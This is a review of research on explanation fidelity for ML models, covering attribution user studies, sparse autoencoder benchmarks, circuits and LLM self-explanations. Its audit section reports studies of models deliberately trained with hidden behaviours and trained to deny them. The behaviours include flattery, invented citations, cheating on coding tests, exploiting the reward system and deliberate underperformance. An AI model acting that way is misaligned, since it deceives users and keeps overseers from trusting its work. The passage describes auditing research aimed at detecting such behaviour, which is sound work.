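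Attributions helped most when two models had similar accuracy. In one case, the models had accuracies of 95% and 98% on the shifted data. Such models would often get the same score on ten examples, and accuracy ranked them correctly only 58% of the time. An attribution measure designed for the task ranked them correctly every time.

Comparisons between different types of language model were less reliable. Accuracy on ten examples identified the better model only 61.0% of the time, while the best attribution measure reached 83.1%, but the researchers had few pairs to test. Some measures nearly always favoured the same model in a pair, whichever examples they used. One was right 99.6% of the time for one pair and never right for another, so it detected a difference between the models without showing which was better.

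With enough labelled data, a developer can choose between models without explanations. For the two newsgroup classifiers, 200 labelled web pages would identify the better one about 99% of the time if their mistakes were independent. Ribeiro and colleagues had 1,638 pages, so they could have chosen without any explanations. When models are much closer in accuracy, a developer needs far more data. Ranking accuracies of 80% and 81% correctly 95% of the time would take about 8,500 examples under the same assumption.

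The shifted data must also represent the conditions in which people will use the model, include enough cases from every important group, and have labels that match the real goal. X-rays from one new hospital may not reveal a fault that appears only at another. When the developer cannot collect data from the places where the model will be used, explanations may provide the only warning of such a fault before release.

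## Whether explanations with high fidelity help the people who use them

Developers who choose an explainer by its fidelity score usually assume that a higher score means a more useful explanation. The best argument for this assumption comes from debugging, where an unfaithful explanation can hide a fault and can lead to a good repair only by luck.

This argument shows at most that fidelity is necessary for debugging. Fidelity is not sufficient, because people also have to understand the explanation, and it has to answer their question. Other uses may not require fidelity. For example, highlighting an odd delivery address can help a fraud analyst decide whether a payment is fraudulent, even if the model ignored the address.

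### Predicting what a model will do

People who understand a model should be able to predict its outputs. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used this idea to test six attribution methods with 1,150 online participants.

In each of three rounds, the participants studied five images with a model's predictions, then predicted the model's output for seven new images. While studying, some saw attribution maps and others saw no explanations. A control group saw maps of the most eye-catching parts of each image, which a program had produced without using the model. Nobody saw explanations while predicting, because a map might reveal the model's output without teaching anything about the model.

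Each model distinguished wolves from huskies, two families of leaves, or two species of fox. The wolf model relied on the background, as in the LIME experiment. The table shows each group's accuracy divided by that of the group without explanations, so 1.34 means 34% more correct predictions.

| Maps shown | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye-catching areas (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
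| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, helped significantly with the wolves. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly with the leaves. No method helped with the foxes.

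Colin and colleagues measured each method's fidelity as 1 minus its deletion score. Fidelity was weakly, and possibly negatively, related to usefulness. Some of the methods with the highest fidelity were among the least useful on the wolf and leaf tasks.

This comparison has only 18 data points, one for each method on each task, and six of them come from the fox task. Deletion scores also depend heavily on the baseline value. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using a deletion score to predict usefulness, but weaker evidence that fidelity itself does not matter.

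Colin and colleagues found that how similar the marked regions of the two classes looked was a better predictor of how much the maps helped. The maps helped less when the regions looked more alike, and those of the two foxes looked very alike. An attribution map can show that a model uses an animal's ears, but even a map with higher fidelity would not show whether the model responds to pointed ears or wide ones.

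### Checking a model's predictions

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to judge whether an image classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the photograph, the predicted label and the classifier's confidence, and most groups also saw one visual aid. The researchers had altered some of the photographs slightly to fool the classifier. The table shows the share of correct judgements.

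| Visual aid | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal perturbation searches for the small areas of a photograph that most raise the score of the predicted class. The object map came from a separate network and did not depend on the classifier. Even so, people who saw it did about as well as people who saw Grad-CAM maps and, on dog breeds, significantly better than people who saw extremal perturbation maps.

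Nguyen and colleagues also correlated people's accuracy with three automatic scores for the Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation maps. The highest correlation was 0.22, and most were close to zero. All three scores measure how well a map matches a box that a person drew around the object, so they test plausibility. The low correlations show that a plausible map may not help, but they don't show whether a faithful one would.

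People's existing knowledge affected the results. For unaltered photographs, the researchers weighted the results to match the mix of easy and hard cases in the full datasets. On ImageNet, people with maps judged up to 88.8% of the labels correctly, while people who saw only the confidence judged 84.8% correctly. A program that accepted every label above a fixed confidence scored 80.8%. On dog breeds, the program scored 81.1%, and people with maps did worse. Most people can recognise everyday objects, but few can tell similar breeds apart, and they can't learn to do so from a map that marks the dog's body.

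### Trust in accurate and inaccurate models

Researchers often ask whether explanations make people trust a model. Greater trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy, so a good explanation should sometimes lower trust.

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied accuracy and fidelity separately. Each participant labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled them again while seeing a classifier's predictions. The three classifiers were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time; the researchers trained the worst one on reversed labels. The screen highlighted the four words that most influenced the prediction, four random words, or none.

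To check fidelity, Papenmeier and colleagues ran the classifiers again on only the influential words or only the random words. The classifiers repeated at least 97% of their original predictions with the influential words and 72% to 77% with the random words. The table shows the average trust that the 286 valid participants reported in a questionnaire, where higher scores mean more trust.

| Classifier's accuracy | Influential words | Random words | No highlights |
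|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the explanation's fidelity did. Fidelity made a clear difference only for the classifier with 76% accuracy, where random highlights lowered trust. Faithful highlights did not raise trust in any classifier.

People's behaviour did not always match their answers. With the 97% classifier, people gave up a correct label to follow a wrong prediction in 36% of the possible cases when they saw influential words, 17% when they saw random words and 6% when they saw no highlights. Faithful explanations may therefore have made the classifier's rare mistakes more convincing. These percentages are rough because each condition had about 32 participants, who each had only about one chance to make this error.

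### Fraud analysts

Lay volunteers may use explanations differently from people who make such decisions for a living. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) worked with three professional fraud analysts who review payments for an online retailer. A model scores each payment for risk, and the analysts decide the cases where the score is neither clearly low nor clearly high.

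The analysts first saw only the payment data, then the data and the score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation. Each explanation listed six features from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, an explainer for models made of decision trees. Half of the payments were fraudulent.

With the data alone, the analysts were right 62% of the time and took an average of 60 seconds per payment. The score cut the time to 45 seconds but lowered accuracy to 51%, about the same as guessing. With explanations, accuracy was 57% to 60% and the average time was 43 to 50 seconds. Explanations seemed to recover much of the accuracy lost with the score, but Jesus and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the score alone and any of the explainers.

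#### The redesigned experiment

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the study with the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. The share of fraud was 15%, as in the analysts' real work, and the analysts could pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague. Each condition had 500 payments, up from 200 or 300. The paper describes the earlier gain in accuracy as significant, which does not match the tests that Jesus and colleagues report.

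The researchers also replaced accuracy with the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions. They assumed that a genuine customer who spends $100 now will spend another $300 later. Blocking that customer's payment costs an average of $80, because half of these customers pay another way and a tenth leave for good. Approving a fraudulent payment of $100 costs $300 for the lost goods, the fees and the risk of attracting more fraud.

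Two new conditions tested whether an explanation's content mattered. Explanations in one condition listed random features from the model's data, and those in the other listed obviously irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

| Shown to the analysts | Revenue lost | Time per payment | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79 s | 76.6% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 s | 82.2% |
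| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 81.9% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 80.9% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 83.2% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56 s | 82.7% |
| With irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62 s | 81.2% |

No explainer significantly changed the revenue lost compared with the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. Random features led to about the same losses as real explanations, so the analysts did not benefit from the information about the model in the explanations.

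Accuracy would have been a misleading measure here. LIME had the highest accuracy but also the highest average loss. Approving every payment would have been 85% accurate, which is higher than the analysts' accuracy in any condition, but would have caught no fraud.

The analysts noticed the difference between real and meaningless explanations, and were less confident with random or irrelevant features than with any real explainer. They felt sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME and 24% with the score alone, but their decisions did not improve with their confidence. A survey of how helpful users find an explanation could therefore have favoured LIME.

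#### What the design may have hidden

Some of these negative results may be due to the experiment's design rather than the explainers. The analysts saw the conditions in a fixed order, with SHAP as the first explainer and the meaningless explanations near the end. By then, they may have learned to ignore explanations, which would make random features look as good as real ones. They also got no feedback on their decisions, so they had little chance to learn when an explanation was worth following.

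The extra time has several possible causes too. At least one analyst checked the explanations against the payment data, which analysts might not do in their daily work. The times also include a ten-minute penalty for each payment passed to a senior colleague. With the score, analysts passed on 2.2% of payments instead of 5.9%, and the resulting drop in penalties accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved.

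The analysts reviewed only payments that the model was unsure about, and a faithful explanation of an uncertain score may not help much. The same explainers might be more useful for a task in which the model has information that people lack. The study had only three analysts, so it also could not show whether less experienced people would benefit more.

### When a correct attribution answers the wrong question

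*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some attributions cannot be useful for some questions, even in a perfect experiment. The proof covers methods that are both complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients.

A method is complete if its attributions always add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model applies a separate function to each feature and adds up the results, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function, value and baseline.

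Suppose a lender's model scores applicants only by how many credit accounts they have, and the baseline is an applicant with no accounts. Because the model has only one feature, completeness means that feature's attribution must equal the applicant's score minus the baseline score. The table shows three possible models and their attributions for an applicant with five accounts.

| Model | Score with 0 accounts | With 3 | With 5 | With 6 | Attribution |
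|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0 |

A and B have the same attribution, but opening a sixth account would raise the score under A and lower it under B. C gives the same scores as A for five and six accounts, but its attribution is zero. An applicant who knows only the attribution cannot tell whether to open another account.

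All three attributions have perfect fidelity to the difference between having no accounts and having five, but the applicant needs to know the difference between five and six. The same problem arises in models with many features because, by linearity, adding functions of income and age to any of these curves doesn't change the attribution for accounts.

#### What the theorem proves

The theorem applies to any class of models rich enough to contain such curves, as neural networks of moderate size are. For any attribution value and any behaviour near the input, the class contains a model that has both. Anyone who judges the behaviour from the attribution alone is therefore subject to this limit:

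specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour, such as a score that rises with another account, when the model has it. Specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out when the model has the alternative behaviour. A rule with a sensitivity of 80% can have a specificity of at most 20%. Someone who ignored the attribution and answered "yes" at random 80% of the time would do as well as the best such rule.

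Both quantities describe the worst case among models in the class. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee but does not show that attributions fail for the models people train in practice.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to judge whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so the results may not apply to attribution maps of larger areas.

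#### What it leaves open

The theorem does not cover very simple models. If a model is a weighted sum, all the methods in the study recover its behaviour exactly. Gradients can also answer questions about sufficiently small changes to the input, because they measure how the output responds to such changes.

A developer can also query the model directly instead of using an attribution. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether a classifier responds to a ten-pixel watermark. With about 20,000 runs on altered inputs, a developer would detect a meaningful response more than 90% of the time without false alarms, if the model's output cannot change faster than a known rate. The spurious score also relies on direct queries, but it needs far fewer runs because the developer already knows which signal to add.

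*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related limit on feature rankings. When features are strongly correlated, no complete ranking can be both faithful and stable. The proof starts from the existence of Rashomon sets. If two equally good models rely mainly on different features of a correlated pair, a faithful ranking must change when the developer replaces one model with the other.

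### Measuring the most an explanation could add

If the value of an explanation depends on the question, a developer can first ask how much any explanation could improve the answer. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) presents a method for this. The paper cites a meta-analysis in which explanations did not significantly improve people's AI-assisted decisions, and argues that researchers need to know whether any improvement was possible.

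The method compares people with an ideal decision-maker, who knows how the available information relates to the correct answer and always makes the best choice. It produces three figures.

Suppose half of a set of hotel reviews are fake, so someone who always gives the same answer is right 50% of the time. Suppose also that an ideal decision-maker who reads the reviews is right 90% of the time. The 40-point difference is the theoretical value, the most any explanation could add for someone who starts with no information about the individual reviews.

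People already notice some of the signs of a fake. If an ideal decision-maker who sees only people's unaided verdicts is right 60% of the time, the remaining 30 points are the human-complementary value. Finally, the researchers show explanations to only some people. If accuracy is 58% without explanations and 65% with them, the behavioural value is 7 points.

The theoretical value does not depend on the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker who has the input and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them, because it adds no information. Explanations can therefore help only because real people overlook or misuse information they already have. None of the three figures includes fidelity, and Guo and colleagues say it is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to improve human understanding.

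#### Earlier studies reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the method to two earlier experiments. In the first, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Their unaided verdicts captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value. LIME heatmaps raised their accuracy by 10 points, and examples of similar reviews raised it by 8.

Heatmaps that marked random words also raised accuracy, by 7 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 10). The interval for LIME was 7 to 13 points, so its advantage over random words is uncertain. Much of the benefit may have come from something other than what the heatmap showed about the model.

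In the second experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. The explanations contained almost no useful information beyond people's own judgments, and their effects ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. Guo and colleagues argue that their method would have predicted this failure before anyone ran the study, but they already knew the results when they applied it. A prediction made in advance would be a stronger test.

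They also compared types of explanation on chest X-rays. Similar past cases contained more information about the disease than LIME or SHAP attributions did, which fits the good results for similar training images on ImageNet. But all the explanations contained little information compared with the X-rays and patient records. A developer could use such an analysis, with a small pilot study of unaided decisions, to rule out an explanation that is unlikely to help before running a full experiment. The ranking is only a guide, because people may not use the information that an explanation contains.

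### How the importance of fidelity varies

Random highlights could help in the hotel experiment if they made people read more carefully, because the correct answer was a fact about the review. The case for fidelity is much stronger in debugging, where people are trying to learn something about the model. However, studies of people looking for faulty models show that they can overlook or misread the evidence in a map.

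Guo and colleagues gave a decision-maker the task of working out whether a text classifier was trained on toxic comments. The explanations listed features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from inside the classifier. The top three features contained nearly all the information needed for the ideal decision, but they raised accuracy by only 2 points, and the top five raised it by 4. A language model made the decisions instead of people, so the experiment shows that a reader can miss available evidence, but not how often a human developer would.

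Some uses, such as credit-denial notices, require fidelity whether or not it improves a decision.

The user's expertise also matters. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) showed 22 computer science students and 22 doctors explanations of invented models that classified butterflies or chest X-rays. Each explanation had a heatmap and a fidelity score close to 0 or 1. The heatmap marked either the area an expert would look at or an unrelated one. Participants rated each model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

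For X-rays, a heatmap that marked the expected area raised the doctors' average rating by 1.8 points when the fidelity score was high and by 1.1 when it was low. A high fidelity score raised the rating by 0.8 points when the heatmap marked the expected area and by 0.1 when it did not. Neither of these two increases was significant after correction for the number of tests. One doctor wrote that the heatmap mattered more than "any F value stats", meaning the fidelity score.

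Han and colleagues conclude that people without expertise rely on the fidelity score instead. The evidence for this is weaker, because only one of the four relevant comparisons was significant, and it came from doctors judging butterflies. For the students judging X-rays, the score made little difference.

Judging by the doctors' ratings, a doctor may still trust a heatmap that marks the right part of the lung, even with a fidelity score of 0.05 printed beside it. It is safer to test the fidelity of explanations before giving them to experts, and to withhold those that fail.

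## Measuring the fidelity of explanations of language models

Most fidelity measures for classifiers track how one class score changes as the developer removes pixels or words. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often no single score captures the behaviour that needs explaining. Researchers have therefore developed other kinds of explanation for language models and other ways to measure the fidelity of those explanations.

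A sparse autoencoder translates a language model's activations, the numbers inside it, into a short list of active features, such as "text about baseball". To test its fidelity, the developer replaces the original activations with ones rebuilt from those features and checks how well the model still predicts text.

A circuit is a small part of a language model that supposedly carries out one task. A replacement model swaps some of the original model's layers for simpler ones that people can read. The fidelity of either is how much of the original model's behaviour it reproduces.

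A self-explanation is the text a model writes about the reasons for its answer. It has no standard fidelity measure, but most tests change the question or the explanation and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

### Loss recovered

An autoencoder's encoder turns an activation, a list of a few thousand numbers, into feature strengths, nearly all of which are zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the few active features. Training penalises reconstruction errors and the number of active features.

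The usual fidelity score is loss recovered, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, define as

loss recovered = (H* − H0) / (Horig − H0)

H is the language model's cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. Horig is the loss of the unaltered model, H* is the loss when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations, and H0 is the loss when those activations are set to zero.

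Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the loss with the reconstruction is 3.2, and the loss with the layer set to zero is 12.0. Loss recovered is then (3.2 − 12.0) / (3.0 − 12.0) = 8.8/9.0, or about 0.98.

This score looks excellent partly because of the baseline, which matters as much here as it does for images. Setting a whole layer to zero damages the model so badly that even a mediocre reconstruction does far better. If the developer instead replaced the activations with their average and the loss was 5.0, the same reconstruction would score 1.8/2.0 = 0.90.

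The remaining 0.2 can also matter in itself. If it is spread evenly across tokens, it lowers the probability of each correct token by about 18%. If it all came from one token in twenty, the loss on those tokens would rise by 4, and the probability of the correct token would fall to about 1/55 of its original value. Those tokens might all be chemical formulas, for which the autoencoder has no good features, but we could not tell this from a score of 0.98.

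Loss recovered also does not show whether the features are readable. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could reconstruct every activation perfectly, using one active feature for each, and still provide no insight. Principal component analysis also reconstructs activations perfectly if it keeps all its components, but nearly all of them are active at once. Developers should therefore compare loss recovered only between autoencoders with similar numbers of active features.

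### Circuits and replacement models

To measure a circuit's fidelity, the developer leaves the circuit running, switches off the rest of the network, and calculates

circuit fidelity = (circuit's score on the task) / (full model's score on the task)

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues identified a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The task score is the margin by which the model rates "Mary" above "John". The circuit, which has 26 attention heads, averaged 3.10 and the full model averaged 3.56, so the circuit's fidelity was 87%.

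A circuit's fidelity score depends on how the developer switches off the rest of the model. Suppose the full model has a margin of 4.0. If the developer replaces the outputs of all the other parts with their averages, the circuit might have a margin of 3.4, or 85% of the full model's. If the developer sets those outputs to zero, the circuit receives inputs unlike any in training, and its margin might fall to 1.0, or 25%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed in 2024 that the fidelity scores of published circuits are highly sensitive to such seemingly minor choices.

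Replacing the outputs of parts outside a circuit with averages can also make the circuit look more complete than it is. If the sentences used to compute the averages all have the same structure, the averages still indicate that a name comes next, and the circuit can use that information. A score can exceed 100% when the parts outside the circuit made the correct answer less likely. A circuit's fidelity therefore means little unless the report states what replaced the other parts and which texts the researchers used.

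Anthropic's 2025 replacement models replace all of a language model's MLP layers, which process each token separately, with simpler components that have readable features. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. This is a harder test than measuring the loss recovered when one layer is replaced, because errors build up across the replaced layers.

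To explain a particular prompt, Anthropic's researchers add the remaining errors back in so that the output matches the original exactly. Because this guarantees the match, the match is not evidence of fidelity. They acknowledge that these error terms are unexplained. The method also copies the model's attention patterns without showing why the model attends to particular tokens. It gave the researchers a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

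### Whether loss recovered predicts usefulness

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because most work on autoencoders judged progress by reconstruction and sparsity alone. They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, and scored them on eight measures, one of which was loss recovered. The other measures test what people might want to do with the features:

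- Sparse probing checks whether one or a few features are enough to recognise a concept, such as the language of a text.
- RAVEL changes features to alter one fact but not others. For example, the model should place Paris in Japan but still give its language as French.
- Absorption measures gaps in features. A feature for "starts with S" might be active on 95% of such words but miss the rest because other features have taken them over.
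- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse, for example, profession with gender. It measures how far the classifier improves when the researchers zero the features for gender.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) zeroes the features for one class and checks that only the classifier for that class gets worse.

The two remaining measures test whether a language model can describe the features and whether changing them can remove dangerous knowledge of biology.

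Loss recovered predicted the other scores poorly. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together, scored slightly worse on loss recovered than the leading designs but did best on five of the eight measures at typical levels of sparsity. The oldest design scored worst on loss recovered, but its versions with more than 200 active features were the best at recognising a concept from a single feature.

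Size had a similar effect. Increasing the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000 generally improved loss recovered but made absorption worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. A developer who chose the larger autoencoder for its fidelity score could end up with more features that miss some of the cases their labels describe, which is a serious problem for anyone who watches a feature to detect a fault.

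#### How reliable the benchmark is

Some of this evidence has since weakened. Chanin (2026), who helped create SAEBench, audited six of its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. Chanin repeated each measurement five times on the same autoencoder to see how much the scores varied by chance. TPP with 50 features averaged 0.094, but two autoencoders' scores would have to differ by 0.083 before a single run of each could reliably show which was better.

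SCR and TPP also failed more basic checks. With 500 features, both scores fell during training, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. Chanin then used artificial activations with known features to build a perfect autoencoder. At the standard setting, SCR ranked it below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders. Sparse probing did better on the artificial data, where its scores rose with the true quality of the autoencoders.

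Chanin recommends that developers stop using SCR and TPP, so Matryoshka autoencoders' good results on these measures are weak evidence of their quality. However, their lead in sparse probing and RAVEL does not depend on either measure.

Small differences between autoencoders are even harder to detect. Chanin trained four variants of one design, three times each, and found that only seven of 34 measures clearly distinguished differences between the variants from random variation. Four of the seven measured reconstruction. Developers can measure reconstruction precisely, but most measures of usefulness are too noisy to show whether a small improvement in reconstruction helps.

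### Detecting and steering concepts

SAEBench mostly compares autoencoders with each other. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares autoencoders with simpler methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models. The concepts came from a public list of labels that a language model wrote for the autoencoders' features.

One task was to detect whether a text contained a concept. The other was to steer the model, by changing its activations, to include the concept in its answers. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

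Detection tests whether a feature's label describes when the feature is active, and steering tests whether the feature has the effect that its label implies. The table shows the average results.

| Method | Detection (ROC AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
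| Autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means subtracts the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. It needs labelled examples (Wu and colleagues used 144 per concept), but it beat the autoencoders on both tasks. A classifier that used only word counts, not the language model's activations, also detected concepts far better than features chosen by their labels.

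The labels caused much of the failure in detection. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose the feature for each concept, the autoencoders' detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, though steering did not improve. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well while its labels mislead a developer, because loss recovered does not measure how accurate the labels are.

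In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the autoencoders should also have had better labels for steering. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with its topics, and looked for features that were active on posts with a particular tag. They dropped rare tags, as well as features that had little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches.

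With these labels, steering Gemma-2-9B scored close to AxBench's LoRA result on several forums, but still below prompting, which also improved with the simpler labels. The experiment shows that some features do what a good label implies, but not that a typical feature does. Jørgensen and Hansen selected the best matches, while Wu and colleagues sampled concepts from the whole list.

### Audits for planted behaviours

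Steering is a limited test of an explanation's value for debugging. A developer who already knows which concept to steer towards can usually just prompt the model, but in debugging the problem is often unknown. Audits are closer to this situation because researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and investigators try to find it without being told what it is.

*AuditBench* cites a 2025 contest in which three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden aim of exploiting its reward system. In another study that year, investigators who could only exchange text with the models failed to identify which ones were deliberately underperforming.

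Human audits are hard to repeat because people remember the answer. AuditBench therefore used an AI agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. The models were also trained not to admit to these behaviours. The agent could always chat with the model, and was given one additional tool at a time. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

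With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second language model to write many text fragments for the audited model to continue, outside the usual chat format. The tool does not need access to the audited model's activations and does not explain them.

The interpretability tools helped with only some models. For models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and had only simple training against confessing, five such tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models that had learned from example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models with stronger training against confessing, the agent did worse with these tools than without them. Autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

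An autoencoder helped the agent discover that one model was sceptical of laws to regulate AI. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in eight of 16 when it also saw the autoencoder's features, several of which concerned regulation and criticism of government. With the text-continuation tool, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

Another model cheated on programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. The autoencoder found a directly relevant feature, for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent did not follow it up and kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent therefore did not miss the cheating because of low fidelity.

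### Predicting natural behaviour

*Would this change your answer?* tests explanations on natural behaviours instead of planted ones. Its pipeline, CHIVE, collects unexpected responses from a language model and edits the prompts to find out what caused them.

Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short function for generating random numbers in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 responses, so the original names had been misleading it.

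Each experiment tests a claim, such as "renaming the inputs would change this behaviour". The claim counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was no more than 15 points. An AI agent reads the original conversation and estimates the probability that the claim is true. An explanation's simulatability is how much it improves these estimates.

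The researchers tried three tools that read activations. One was a sparse autoencoder, and the other two describe activations in words or answer questions about them. None improved the agent's predictions for either of the two main models. The result was the same with agents from three AI companies, and an overnight search for better prompts and settings did not change it.

The tools changed the agent's predictions, but they misled it about as often as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. The tool that describes activations in words produced an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims. An explanation can therefore be accurate about which concepts are active without showing what would change the model's behaviour.

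The test excludes methods that alter activations, because they could come close to running the experiment itself. The negative result therefore applies only to tools that read activations without altering them. It also does not rule out that these tools could suggest new ideas to test, because the agent received each claim ready-made.

### Tests of self-explanations

To test whether a language model's explanation of its own answer is true, researchers often plant a hint in the question, such as a suggested answer, and then remove it. If removing the hint changes the model's answer, the hint influenced that answer, and a faithful explanation should have mentioned it.

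Hints in prompts make it easy to check whether a model's explanation is faithful, but good results with them may not carry over to ordinary questions. *Would this change your answer?* cites a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on a test with hints but by only 2 on a more general test.

Training on more varied examples may help. After being trained to predict whether CHIVE's edits would change their own behaviour, models improved on new behaviours, on prompts from another source and on questions with hints. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words gave weaker and mixed results.

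#### Whether people can use them

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) measured simulatability with yes-or-no questions. Each participant saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question, such as one with an added fact or with "all" changed to "some". Participants made this prediction first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, then with it.

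The explanations made the 28 participants much more confident but hardly more accurate. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Even this small gain may be partly due to practice, because the explanations always came second.

Some explanations misled people. One participant correctly predicted the model's next answer at first, but changed the prediction after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs. The comparison did not determine how the model would answer next.

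The gains were far larger when language models replaced the participants. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. However, without explanations, the weaker judge was only 40.5% accurate on one type of question, which is worse than guessing. The score probably counted refusals to guess as errors, so some of the gain may come from the judges answering more often.

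The model judges agreed with people on only about 60% of the questions that both answered, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Tests with model judges therefore can't replace tests with people. Hong and Roth conclude that self-explanations can help users understand a model, but their results with people support only a small benefit.

#### Whether fidelity scores help to choose them

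Self-explanations can also serve as examples in a prompt, showing the model how to reach a correct answer. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl et al., 2026) tests whether the most faithful self-explanations make the best examples, using four language models, six datasets and two fidelity measures.

One measure averages the scores from three tests, which check whether questions about the explanation can be answered from it, whether the model's answer changes when the explanation is rewritten to support a different answer, and whether the model detects that important words are missing from the question. The researchers labelled the top quarter of explanations on each dataset "faithful" and the rest "unfaithful".

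For the other measure, the model edits the explanation to support a different answer, then answers the original question given the edited explanation. If the model switches to the new answer, the explanation counts as faithful. A switch shows that the explanation can influence the model, but a model that follows any text in its input would also pass.

The two measures disagreed on about half of the explanations. Some disagreement was inevitable, because one measure always labelled only a quarter of them faithful. Even so, two unrelated measures could easily disagree as often, so developers who relied on different measures might choose quite different explanations.

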